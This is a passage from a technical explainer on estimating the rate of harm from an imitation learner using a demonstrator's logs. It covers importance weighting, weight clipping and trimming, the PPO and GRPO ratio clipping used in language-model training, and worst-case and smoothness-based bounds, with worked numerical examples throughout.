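| Empirical Bernstein | Largest weight (100) | 0.86 |
| Largest weight times the upper bound on $d_E(B)$ | Largest weight (100) | 0.30 |
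| Cantelli's inequality | $\chi^2$ (0.98) | 0.19 |
| Normal approximation or simple bootstrap | Neither | 0 |

The last bound is false, and the valid ones are too loose to be useful. If the learner ran for 1,000 episodes and ten were harmful, the bound would be about 0.017.

An engineer cannot get the information in the middle column from the log either. Using the largest weight in this log, 0.99, as $b$ would give an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.0085, which is below the true rate. The same method would give a bound below the true rate for about 90% of logs, although the bound should fail at most 5% of the time.

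Jiang and Li note that strict confidence intervals are usually too wide in practice, so people use normal approximations. *Bootstrapping with Models* reports that *bootstrapping*, which resamples the logged episodes many times and measures the spread of the results, can need a tenth as much data as strict bounds. But if the log contains no harm, the resampled logs won't either. The paper's own methods add a learned model of the environment, which helps only if the model is accurate in the dangerous states.

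Other methods replace one assumption with another. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) obtains tighter bounds than the main competing methods, but only for single decisions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids weighting episodes. Its bounds are the highest and lowest values implied by the value functions in a chosen class that fit the log well enough. The true value function has to belong to that class, so where there is no data, the bounds depend on how smooth the engineer assumes the function to be.

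The weighted bounds also assume that the demonstrator's choices depend only on information in the log. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian the sensors missed violates this assumption. If the demonstrator never enters part of $B$, a bound based on weights covers only the harm in the part it enters, whatever the confidence level. Covering the rest requires separate worst-case bounds.

### Choosing where the samples come from

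Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events when the analyst can choose the sampling distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the ideal choice for harmful outputs, a sampler that produces only harmful outputs, in proportion to the target model's probability of each. Every weight would then equal the true harm rate, and the variance would be zero. Sampling from this distribution is usually infeasible, but a good approximation greatly reduces the number of samples needed. A careful demonstrator is a very poor approximation because it rarely produces harmful outputs.

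Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, build such a sampler by perturbing a language model's weights. In their most verifiable settings, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$. In robotics, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) studies a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. The paper's sampler favours critical scenarios but mixes in others, so every scenario has some chance of being sampled. However, aiming a sampler roughly at the event may not be enough. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that a classical sampler centred on the most likely way for an event to happen still loses relative accuracy as the event becomes rarer.

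An engineer can supplement a fixed log with a few new episodes. The method of Li, Bi and Ding estimates the environment's dynamics from the log, predicts which states the target policy will visit, and designs a *probe* policy to fill the gaps in the data. It chooses the probe that minimises the chi-squared divergence between the target's occupancy measure and the combined data, subject to the flow constraint, and updates the design as results arrive. On the grid with 100 logged episodes, five such probes reduced the squared error from 8.8 to 0.085. Five runs of the target policy reduced it to 0.74, and five random probes reduced it only to 8.5.

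In the running example, adding 100 learner episodes to the demonstrator's 1,000 lowers the largest weight from 100 to 10 and the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.0095. The learner episodes alone would give a standard deviation of 0.00995, so the demonstrator's log contributes almost nothing to the estimate of harm. Outside a simulator, about one of the 100 learner episodes would cause real harm.

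## Clipping large weights

The simplest remedy for a few very large importance weights is *clipping*, also called truncation or winsorising. It replaces every weight above a chosen maximum $M$ with $M$ and keeps all the data. (Some authors call this trimming, but that word more often means dropping data points.) A clipped estimate varies much less from one log to the next, but it understates harm, and the error is largest where the learner differs most from the demonstrator.

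### What a cap removes

With $h$ again equal to 1 for an episode that enters $B$ and 0 otherwise, the clipped estimate and its expected value are

$$\hat H_M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(W(\tau_i),M)\,h(\tau_i),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat H_M]=d_\pi(B)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[h\cdot\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{M}{W}\right)\right]$$

Clipping reduces the contribution of an episode with weight $W > M$ to a fraction $M/W$ of its correct value. An episode with $W = 2M$, for example, loses half its contribution. As the demonstrator's probability of producing the episode goes to zero, $W$ goes to infinity and the fraction kept goes to zero. Ordinary importance weighting already misses harm in episodes the demonstrator never produces, and clipping also undercounts harm in episodes it rarely produces.

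In return, the variance is at most $M\,d_\pi(B)/n$, which is finite even when the unclipped weights have infinite variance. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that the estimate is unbiased but may have infinite variance with no cap, and is always zero with a cap of zero.

The table shows the effect of clipping on the running example, with 1,000 logged episodes and a true harm rate of 0.01. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error size that combines bias and standard deviation.

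| Cap $M$ | Expected estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.0032 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

A cap of 10 reduces the typical error, the usual standard for judging an estimator, by more than two thirds, but it also reduces the expected estimate to a tenth of the true harm rate. The typical error is smallest at a cap of about 9, where it is only 5% lower than if we ignored the log and always estimated zero. An engineer who chooses $M$ to minimise mean squared error will therefore underestimate the harm rate by about 90% on average.

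Clipping biases the estimate because the clipped weights correspond to a different learner, whose probability for each episode is the smaller of $d_\pi$ and $M\,d_E$. Prinster and colleagues deliberately build a policy of this form, and it is safer than the uncapped one. But if an engineer clips only the evaluation and deploys the uncapped policy, the evaluation gives the capped policy's harm rate (apart from a small rescaling). The expected estimate therefore cannot exceed $M\,d_E(B)$, however often the deployed policy enters $B$.

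Clipping also affects confidence bounds. For a non-negative reward, clipping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. An upper bound on clipped harm may not be a valid upper bound on true harm, for the same reason. If a 1,000-episode log contains no harm, the empirical Bernstein upper bound falls from 0.86 to 0.086 with a cap of 10, and to 0.0086 with a cap of 1. The last figure is below the true rate of harm, even though it looks like good evidence of safety.

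In long episodes, a cap can remove much more than rare events. In the earlier left-right example, capping the weight of a 100-step episode at 10 removes more than a third of the learner's probability. If harm is independent of turning, the estimated harm rate is too low by the same proportion. If we instead subtract the estimated probability of a safe episode from 1, as described earlier, clipping errs towards caution, but it gives a harm rate of about 0.37 for a learner that never causes harm.

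### Choosing the cap

A fixed cap leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) lets the cap grow with the sample instead:

$$w_i=\min\left(W_i,\ \sqrt n\,\bar W\right)$$

where $\bar W$ is the average weight. Since $\bar W$ is close to 1, the variance shrinks at least as fast as roughly $1/\sqrt n$, while the rising cap gradually removes the bias. Ionides proves that under weak conditions the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the log grows.

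How soon the rising cap helps depends on the largest ratio. In the running example, the cap is about 32 for 1,000 episodes, so the estimate averages about a third of the true harm rate. The ratio on $B$ is 100, which the cap reaches at about 10,000 episodes. If the demonstrator entered $B$ only once in a million episodes, the ratio would be 10,000, and the cap would not reach it until 100 million episodes. If the demonstrator never enters $B$, the estimate is not consistent, because the data contain no episodes from $B$ to weight.

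Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, add that Ionides's cap biases the reported error as well as the estimate. They replace the largest weights with values from a fitted curve, which reduces the bias.

Epidemiologists more often set the cap at a percentile of the observed weights, such as the 99th. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, tested caps from the 99th percentile down to the 50th on simulated studies of 500 patients. A cap at the 87th percentile reduced the bias from 30.3% to 6.5% when a simple logistic regression had estimated the propensity scores badly, but no cap helped when the scores came from boosted regression trees, a more flexible method. The best percentile varied from case to case, and lowering the cap past that point increased the bias substantially. Lee and colleagues advise analysts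 to improve the propensity model first, and warn that analysts who can freely choose the cap could pick one that gives the result they want.

In those simulations, clipping helped mainly by suppressing mistakes in the weights. But large weights can also be correct when overlap is thin. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) uses simulations to isolate that problem. One imitates a study of HIV patients who have regular checkups and stay on treatment once they start. In the setting below, 90% of patients automatically start treatment if their immune-cell count is under 400 at a checkup, so the data contain few untreated patients in poor health. The true treatment coefficient is −1.5, and negative values mean a lower risk of death. Each row summarises 1,000 simulated studies of 500 patients, and the caps also raise the smallest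 weights to the matching low percentile.

| Percentile caps | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1st and 99th | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5th and 95th | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

The mild cap reduced the typical error by a third. The tighter cap made the estimates less variable, but they missed most of the treatment's benefit. In the most severe settings, patients who were never treated wrongly appeared to survive longer than those who were always treated, and clipping made this error larger. Spreafico explains that the largest weights often belong to patients in the rare but informative group, here untreated patients in poor health, so clipping reduces the influence of the evidence the analyst most needs.

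In a second simulation, however, where patients could stop and restart treatment, capping weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles increased the bias of most estimates but gave lower typical errors than the milder caps. Spreafico recommends trying several caps and reporting how the estimates change.

Percentile caps are a particularly poor choice for rare harms. In the running example, far fewer than 1% of logged episodes enter $B$, so the 99th percentile of the weights is almost always 0.99, the weight of a safe episode. If the log contains a visit to $B$, this cap reduces its weight from 100 to 0.99. The expected value of the harm estimate becomes 0.0001, which is the demonstrator's harm rate, not the learner's. Trying several caps would not reveal the problem in most logs, because most contain no visits to $B$ and give an estimate of zero under every cap.

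### Using a model above the cap

Instead of shrinking large weights, an analyst can stop using them and predict the outcome. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) introduced an estimator called SWITCH that does this for single decisions. For a situation $x$ and an action $a$, let $W(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_E(a\mid x)$, and let $\hat h(x,a)$ be a model's prediction of harm. Then

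$$\hat H_{\text{switch}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[W_i h_i\,\mathbb 1\{W_i\le M\}+\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat h(x_i,a)\,\mathbb 1\{W(x_i,a)>M\}\right]$$

The first term is ordinary importance weighting for actions with small weights. The second covers every large-weight action the learner might take, including actions the demonstrator never took, so it can include harm that clipping and ordinary weighting both miss. *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching* (2021) notes that a doubly robust estimate can replace the first term.

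Unlike a doubly robust estimate, SWITCH does not use the logged outcomes to correct the model's errors above the cap. This avoids the variance that large weights would add, but any bias in the model passes directly into the estimate. With a well-chosen cap, the estimator is minimax optimal, meaning its worst-case error is as low as possible up to a constant factor.

The model therefore has to predict harm for the actions on which it has the least data. If the learner takes high-weight actions with total probability $p$, the demonstrator takes them with probability less than $p/M$. With $p=0.01$ and $M=10$, a log of 1,000 decisions contains fewer than one example on average, so a model trained on that log has to extrapolate from safer actions. As with the doubly robust estimate, if the log contains no harm, this part of the estimate will probably be zero. If high-weight actions always cause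 harm, it should be 0.01.

The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the probability of each action the learner might take. The learner's policy gives this probability for a single decision, but for a whole episode the analyst also needs a model of the environment to work out how often the learner reaches states absent from the log. This adds a second thing to extrapolate.

A hard threshold creates a smaller problem. *CAB* (2018) points out that the estimate can jump when a tiny change in the policy moves an action across the threshold, and that changing the threshold can have erratic effects. The jumps also rule out SWITCH as an objective for gradient-based training. The paper proposes blending the two estimates continuously. For example, the blend could keep the fraction $M/W$ that clipping keeps and use the model for the remaining $1-M/W$. This smooths the transition, but for very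 large weights nearly all of the estimate still comes from the model.

### Clipping in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models uses clipping for a different purpose. A model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program scores them, and training makes the better responses more likely. Generating responses is expensive, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated model, and the algorithm computes a ratio for each *token* (a word or part of a word):

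$$r_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}$$

The denominator is the same model from a few updates earlier. No human or other demonstrator appears in it.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and its popular variant GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) maximise the average of

$$\min\bigl(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

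where the *advantage* $A_t$ is positive for better-than-expected responses and negative for worse ones. GRPO computes it by comparing several responses to the same prompt. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once an update has made a token from a good response more than 20% likelier, that token stops contributing to the gradient, and so does a token from a bad response once it is more than 20% less likely. This removes the incentive to move further, though updates from other tokens can still push the ratio outside the range.

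Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separate the two jobs the ratio does by writing out the gradient for one token:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb 1_{\text{clip}}}_{\text{limits movement}}\cdot A_t\cdot\underbrace{r_t}_{\text{corrects for old data}}\cdot\nabla\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid\text{text so far})$$

Researchers removed GRPO's correction and its clipping separately while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch. GRPO trained almost as well without the correction but became unstable without clipping. Removing the correction was also harmless in three GRPO variants, DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO.

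*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing clipping increased the size of the gradient to 20,179% of the baseline, or about 200 times. Clipping has a drawback here too, since the ordinary clipped update was almost the same size as one made with fresh data but pointed about 47° away from it. The clipped tokens mostly had low probability under the old model, because the ratios of such tokens vary most, so a uniform cap mainly affects rare cases, as in the HIV simulations.

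The finding that clipping matters more than the correction has several exceptions:

- **Smaller updates.** Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, stayed stable without clipping for 300 steps. Its final reward was 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping.
- **Fresh data.** With only one update per batch, the old and new models are identical when the update is computed. The ratio is always 1, so clipping never takes effect, and GRPO eventually collapsed.
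- **Another form of restraint.** An objective with neither a ratio nor clipping, modelled on a method called GPG, collapsed within 120 to 180 steps, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilised it.
- **Very old data.** The bias from leaving out the correction grows as the two models move apart. Zhang and colleagues expect the correction to matter more in that case.

Their own method, LGPO, uses no ratio. It ignores responses whose average token probability under the current model is above about 0.86, and it stayed stable even with fresh data. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so learning from fewer responses does not by itself explain the stability. These experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers, and larger models may behave differently.

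Off-policy evaluation still needs the correction. Zhang and colleagues could remove it because their two models were only a few updates apart and most ratios were close to 1. If a learner causes harm a hundred times as often as its demonstrator, the ratio is 100 on the harmful behavior, and without the correction the estimate is the demonstrator's harm rate instead of the learner's.

### Token, prefix and sequence ratios

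The usual correction in PPO and GRPO is also incomplete. A token's ratio adjusts for how the new model would choose that token, but not for how likely the new model was to write the text before it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, prove that the exact weight for the gradient at token $t$ is the *prefix ratio*, the product of all the token ratios so far:

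$$r_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}r_k$$

In the earlier split of the occupancy ratio, the token ratio is only the action part.

The difference between token and prefix ratios grows quickly with length. If every token's ratio is 1.01, no token comes near a limit of 1.2, but the prefix ratio is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. GSPO uses a *sequence ratio*, the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response. In this example it is 1.01, outside the range of 0.998 to 1.002 that Lei and colleagues used for GSPO. Sequence-level clipping can therefore detect a small, consistent drift that token-level clipping misses, but it may also discard a whole response because of changes near its end.

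Lei and colleagues tested the methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using responses 32 to 47 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. Their own method, MinPRO, multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the response.

| Method | Ratio | No added delay | 32–47 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 57.8 | 46.4 |
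| GSPO | Sequence | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| CISPO | Token, capped without dropping the token | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| MinPRO | Token times earlier minimum | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With still older responses, MinPRO scored 58.3, while a version that used the exact correction, the full prefix product, scored 52.7. The product is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with episode length, as it does for any such weight, so training with a biased substitute can produce a better model.

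*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still measures movement with the prefix ratio, but takes its geometric mean to control the effect of length. It bases the clipping range on $r_{1:t}-1-\log r_{1:t}$, whose average over the old model's responses equals the KL divergence from the old model's distribution over prefixes to the new one's. In training with old data, EPIC scored 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use token-level clipping, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip at the sequence level.

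### Why stable training is not evidence of overlap

The ratios in a clipped run compare the model with a recent version of itself. They give no information about $d_\pi/d_E$, the ratio of the learner to a safe demonstrator, unless someone has separately shown that the old model was close to that demonstrator. Without that evidence, an engineer who sees steady rewards and ratios near 1 can't conclude that the model has stayed close to safe behaviour.

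Small steps also add up, because each new batch resets the comparison. If every round made an action 20% more likely, its probability could rise from one in a million to nearly one after 76 rounds. Zhang and colleagues' main runs lasted 500 steps. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would limit the total movement, but three language-model studies that compare clipping methods leave it out of their standard runs.

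The overlap condition offers little reassurance about safety. Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the old model gives positive probability to any text the new one can produce. Language models normally satisfy this because they give every token some probability, including tokens that begin a harmful response. If the model learned to produce such responses often, later batches would contain many of them, and overlap with the model's own data would improve as the model became more dangerous.

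In Zhang and colleagues' runs with fresh data, overlap with the training data was perfect at every update, but the model still moved far from the reference model it started from.

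## Trimming and reweighting in causal inference

An analyst can drop data points with extreme weights (*trimming*) or gradually reduce their influence (*overlap weighting*) instead of capping the weights. Medical researchers use both methods to compare treated and untreated patients, and both change the population under study. An engineer can apply them to a learner and a demonstrator, but they remove or downweight the states that only the learner is likely to enter.

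### Propensity scores and discriminators

As before, the pool contains equal numbers of learner and demonstrator episodes, and an episode counts as treated if it came from the learner. The propensity score is then $e=d_\pi/(d_\pi+d_E)$, which equals one minus the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, define *strict overlap* as the condition that $\eta\le e\le 1-\eta$ everywhere, for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. With equal samples, this is the same as requiring

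$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\ \le\ \frac{d_\pi}{d_E}\ \le\ \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

so scores between 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to ratios between 1/9 and 9.

This correspondence depends on the sample sizes. If the engineer pools ten learner episodes for every demonstrator episode, behaviour that is equally common in both has a score of 0.91. A rule that drops scores above 0.9 would then discard every episode in the running example.

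### Two ways to drop the extremes

The best-known trimming rule comes from Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*. It discards everyone whose estimated propensity score lies outside the range 0.1 to 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), derives the rule in full. If outcomes are equally noisy for all patients, treated or not, the variance of the estimated average effect over a set $A$ of patients is proportional to

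$$\frac{1}{\Pr(X\in A)}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}\ \middle|\ X\in A\right]$$

Dropping patients increases the first factor, but dropping those with extreme scores also reduces the second. The variance is lowest when a patient is dropped if $1/(e(1-e))$ is more than twice its average among the patients who remain. The cutoff depends on how the scores are distributed, but in all the distributions Crump and colleagues tried, the 0.1 to 0.9 rule gave a variance within 4% of the lowest possible.

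Trimming can greatly improve precision. One job-training dataset contains 185 trainees, who had earned about $1,500 on average in an earlier year, and a comparison group of 2,490 people from a general survey, who had earned about $19,000. Optimal trimming kept only 312 of the 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of about 160,000.

*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) avoids a cutoff by weighting each patient by the probability of being in the other group, which is $1-e$ for treated patients and $e$ for untreated patients. Each type of patient then counts in proportion to $e(1-e)$, which is largest when a patient is equally likely to be in either group. Under the same assumption about noise, these overlap weights give the estimate with the lowest variance of any weights that balance the two groups.

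They also remove the arbitrary choice of where to trim. When Li and colleagues compared medical spending by White and Hispanic Americans, the estimated gap ranged from $611 to $1,326 depending on that choice.

The table applies both methods to the running example, with equal numbers of learner and demonstrator episodes.

| | Episodes that enter $B$ | All other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio $d_\pi/d_E$ | 100 | 0.99 |
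| Propensity score $e$ | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Kept by the 0.1 to 0.9 rule | No | Yes |
| Overlap weight $e(1-e)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 |

After trimming, the harm rate is zero. With overlap weights it is 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the learner's true rate. If the learner entered $B$ in half of its episodes instead of one in a hundred, the overlap-weighted rate would rise only to 0.0003. Both methods precisely estimate the harm rate in a population where harm is absent or very rare.

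The engineer also gains little precision in return. By the variance formula above, dropping $B$ reduces the variance by only about 11%.

Restricting the question to the learner's own episodes does not help. The medical equivalent is the average effect on treated patients. Yang and Ding (2018), in *Asymptotic inference of causal effects with observational studies*, explain that researchers estimating this effect should drop treated patients with scores near 1, because few untreated patients resemble them. In the running example, the learner's visits to $B$ have scores near 1.

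### Why medicine can change the question

Yang and Ding give the example of a chemotherapy that doctors never use for stage I breast cancer. Researchers studying it restrict their population to patients with stages II to IV. The study can still be useful, because stage I patients will continue to receive other care and their treatment doesn't depend on the result.

Overlap weights have a similar justification. They give the most weight to patients with scores near one half. Li and colleagues argue that doctors often disagree about these patients, so research on them may be the most useful. In a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, a heart-catheter procedure reduced 30-day survival by an estimated 6.5 percentage points with overlap weights (standard error 1.3) and 5.9 points with ordinary inverse-probability weights (standard error 2.5).

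A deployed learner can still enter $B$ even if an analyst excluded $B$ from the study. The trimmed estimate would describe the deployed system only if the engineer also changed the system, for example by giving a human control whenever $e$ exceeds 0.9. Even then, the estimate would not cover what happens after the handover.

Crump and colleagues do not argue that the trimmed population is interesting in itself, and they recommend reporting its estimate alongside the one for the full population. They add that trimming may suit researchers who want to know whether a treatment harms *at least some* group. This reason carries over to safety when the learner causes harm where overlap is good, because the engineer then has precise evidence against deploying it. The engineer learns nothing about $B$ from finding no harm there.

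D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming does not change the average treatment effect being estimated if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In imitation learning, this condition would mean that replacing the demonstrator with the learner adds as much risk on an empty road as next to a cliff.

### Overlap with many variables

Analysts often adjust for as many variables as they can to reduce the risk of missing a common cause of treatment and outcome. D'Amour and colleagues show that adjusting for more variables also makes overlap harder to achieve. Each variable gives a classifier more information about which group a case belongs to, but strict overlap limits how accurate any classifier can be. With $\eta=0.1$, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time.

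Strict overlap therefore forces the two groups to be alike on average. For $p$ variables and groups of equal size,

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\bigl\lvert\mu_{\pi,k}-\mu_{E,k}\bigr\rvert\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

where $\mu_{\pi,k}$ and $\mu_{E,k}$ are the two groups' means for variable $k$, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance in any direction within either group. If the variables are independent with variance 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the average gap can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 variables, 0.27 for 100 and 0.027 for 10,000. The limit need not tighten in this way if the variables are strongly correlated, because $\lambda$ then grows with $p$.

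Long histories have the same problem, since each step adds variables. With $\eta=0.1$, strict overlap limits the total KL divergence between the two distributions to about 1.76 nats. A history's divergence is the sum of the average divergences added at each step, so a 1,000-token text allows an average of only 0.0018 nats per token.

In the earlier left-right example, the demonstrator turns left half the time and the learner 61% of the time, which adds about 0.024 nats of KL divergence per step. This accumulated divergence rules out strict overlap beyond 72 steps, but overlap already fails after nine, because nine right turns in a row are 9.4 times as likely under the demonstrator as under the learner.

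Trimming does not solve this problem. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of data it keeps is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by $\eta$. After 500 steps of the left-right example, the best classifier misidentifies about 0.6% of episodes, so the 0.1 to 0.9 rule ($\eta = 0.1$) can keep at most about 6% of them, and it actually keeps about 2%. Trimming on the full history would therefore discard almost every episode, safe or not, even though turning left slightly more often may be completely harmless.

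The usual remedy is to replace the history with a short summary. If the summary contains everything that distinguishes the two groups, overlap in the summary guarantees overlap in the full history. In the left-right example, the number of left turns is such a summary, but it separates the two policies as well as the full history does.

The other kind, a *prognostic score*, contains everything that affects the outcome. If harm depends only on speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, overlap in those two variables is enough, and the number of left turns can be ignored. Using such a score can greatly improve overlap, but the engineer has to know what harm depends on. If braking distance also depends on brake temperature, the summary will assign the same state to a safe approach and a dangerous one, and the engineer cannot detect the mistake from a log with no visits to $B$.

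### Worst-case bounds

An engineer can keep the original question by accepting a range instead of a single number. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) divide a policy's value into a part that can be estimated from the log and a part that cannot. Their motivating cases are high-stakes settings, where an organisation may want its logging policy never to take certain actions but still want to evaluate policies that would.

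Let $O$ be the region where overlap is adequate and $H_O$ the probability that the learner causes harm there. Since harm is either 0 or 1,

$$H_O\ \le\ d_\pi(B)\ \le\ H_O+\bigl(1-d_\pi(O)\bigr)$$

The upper limit assumes that the learner causes harm every time it leaves $O$. Trimming keeps only the first term, which is a misleading estimate by itself, and adding the second term gives a valid bound.

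In the running example, let $O$ be the region the 0.1 to 0.9 rule keeps. The learner causes no harm in $O$ and leaves it in 1% of episodes, so its harm rate is between 0 and 0.01. The true rate is 0.01 because every episode that leaves $O$ is harmful.

The engineer has to estimate both terms. Suppose the demonstrator's 1,000 episodes contain no harm, and 1,000 simulated learner episodes leave $O$ ten times. If the engineer knows that the density ratio inside $O$ is about 1, the 95% upper bound on harm is about 0.022, compared with 0.19 to above 1 for the earlier bounds from the log alone. Much of the improvement comes from running the learner, but the simulator only has to model where the learner goes, not harm.

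The bound is useful only if the learner rarely leaves $O$. To show that the learner's harm rate is below 0.001, the engineer must first show that it leaves $O$ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. A learner with a harmless habit that the demonstrator lacks could fail this test.

The bound also depends on the overlap threshold. A stricter threshold removes more of the large weights but assumes the worst case for more of the learner's behaviour. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* gives a way to compare many thresholds and report the narrowest interval while keeping the stated confidence level, which is not guaranteed when choosing the narrowest of several ordinary confidence intervals.

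A stricter region widens intervals by an amount that varies between designs. In simulations, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) compares a region enclosing all the data with one trimmed to 99% of it. In one design, trimming typically made the intervals 7% wider, and in one setting of that design it reduced the largest estimated ratio from 572 to 39. In another design, the intervals were 30% wider, and the largest ratio still reached its cap.

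### Assuming that harm changes gradually

The worst case is often too pessimistic, because a state just outside the log may be much like one inside it. Khan and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by assuming that the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For the probability of harm $h(x)$ in an unsupported situation $x$, this gives

$$h(x)\ \le\ \min_i\bigl[\hat h(x_i)+L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\bigr]$$

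where the $x_i$ are supported situations and $\hat h$ is a model fitted to them. The model has to be accurate only where it has data.

Suppose the learner leaves the supported region in 5% of episodes, and each time ends up 2 metres from a logged state where the probability of harm is zero. If the probability of harm rises by at most 0.1 per metre, it is at most 0.2 in those episodes, so they add at most 0.01 to the harm rate. Without that limit on how fast it rises, they could add up to 0.05.

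Harm often changes abruptly. A car that passes a wall with 10 centimetres to spare causes no damage, but one 10 centimetres closer hits it. Harm then rises by 10 per metre, a hundred times the assumed limit, and with $L=10$ the bound in this example is no better than the worst case. Khan and colleagues say that the variables and distance should be chosen using knowledge of the problem, and suggest varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

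Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, develop this into a test of trimmed results. They show why the test is needed with a single-variable simulation, in which they trimmed at whichever of five cutoffs gave the shortest confidence interval. As overlap got worse, the interval moved away from the true effect.

Their method uses an ordinary confidence interval where overlap is good and a worst-case interval elsewhere. They then increase $L$ until the conclusion changes, and use data from the region of good overlap to judge whether a value that large is plausible. If an engineer in the example above can tolerate a harm rate of 0.01, the conclusion fails once $L$ exceeds 0.1 per metre.

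This helps state what a safety claim depends on, but the comparison with observed data can mislead. If a careful demonstrator's log contains no harm, the observed probability of harm is zero throughout, so any positive $L$ looks pessimistic. The engineer would need a value for $L$ from crash tests, physics or a simulator.

### Extrapolating from easier questions

Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, use overlap weights as a step towards the original answer. They weight each type of patient by

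$$\bigl(e(1-e)\bigr)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ these are the overlap weights, and with $\beta=0$ everyone counts equally, as in the original question. Estimates are more stable at larger values of $\beta$, so the method calculates estimates at several of these values, fits a polynomial to them and extrapolates to $\beta=0$. In simulations with limited overlap, it was more accurate than ordinary inverse-probability weighting.

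Rare harms make the curve hard to extrapolate to $\beta=0$. Suppose an effect equals 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere in the running example's pooled data, so its true average is 0.005. Its exact weighted averages at $\beta=0.5$, 0.75 and 1 are 0.0010, 0.00045 and 0.0002. A quadratic through these points gives 0.003 at $\beta=0$, which is much closer than the overlap-weighted figure of 0.0002 but still 40% too low. This error arises even without sampling noise. An engineer whose log contains no harm would estimate zero at every $\beta$ and extrapolate to zero.

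Orihara and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on extrapolation, now along a curve of related effects. The method cannot recover the effect in a region with no overlap. If $e$ is exactly 1 there, the region has zero weight for every positive $\beta$, so no point on the curve contains information about it.

### Adjusting at every step

So far the analyst has trimmed cases once, based on their initial characteristics, which misses overlap violations that arise during treatment. For example, a patient who could have received either treatment at first may later become too ill for one of them. An imitation learner can likewise start in a familiar state and reach an unfamiliar one many steps later.

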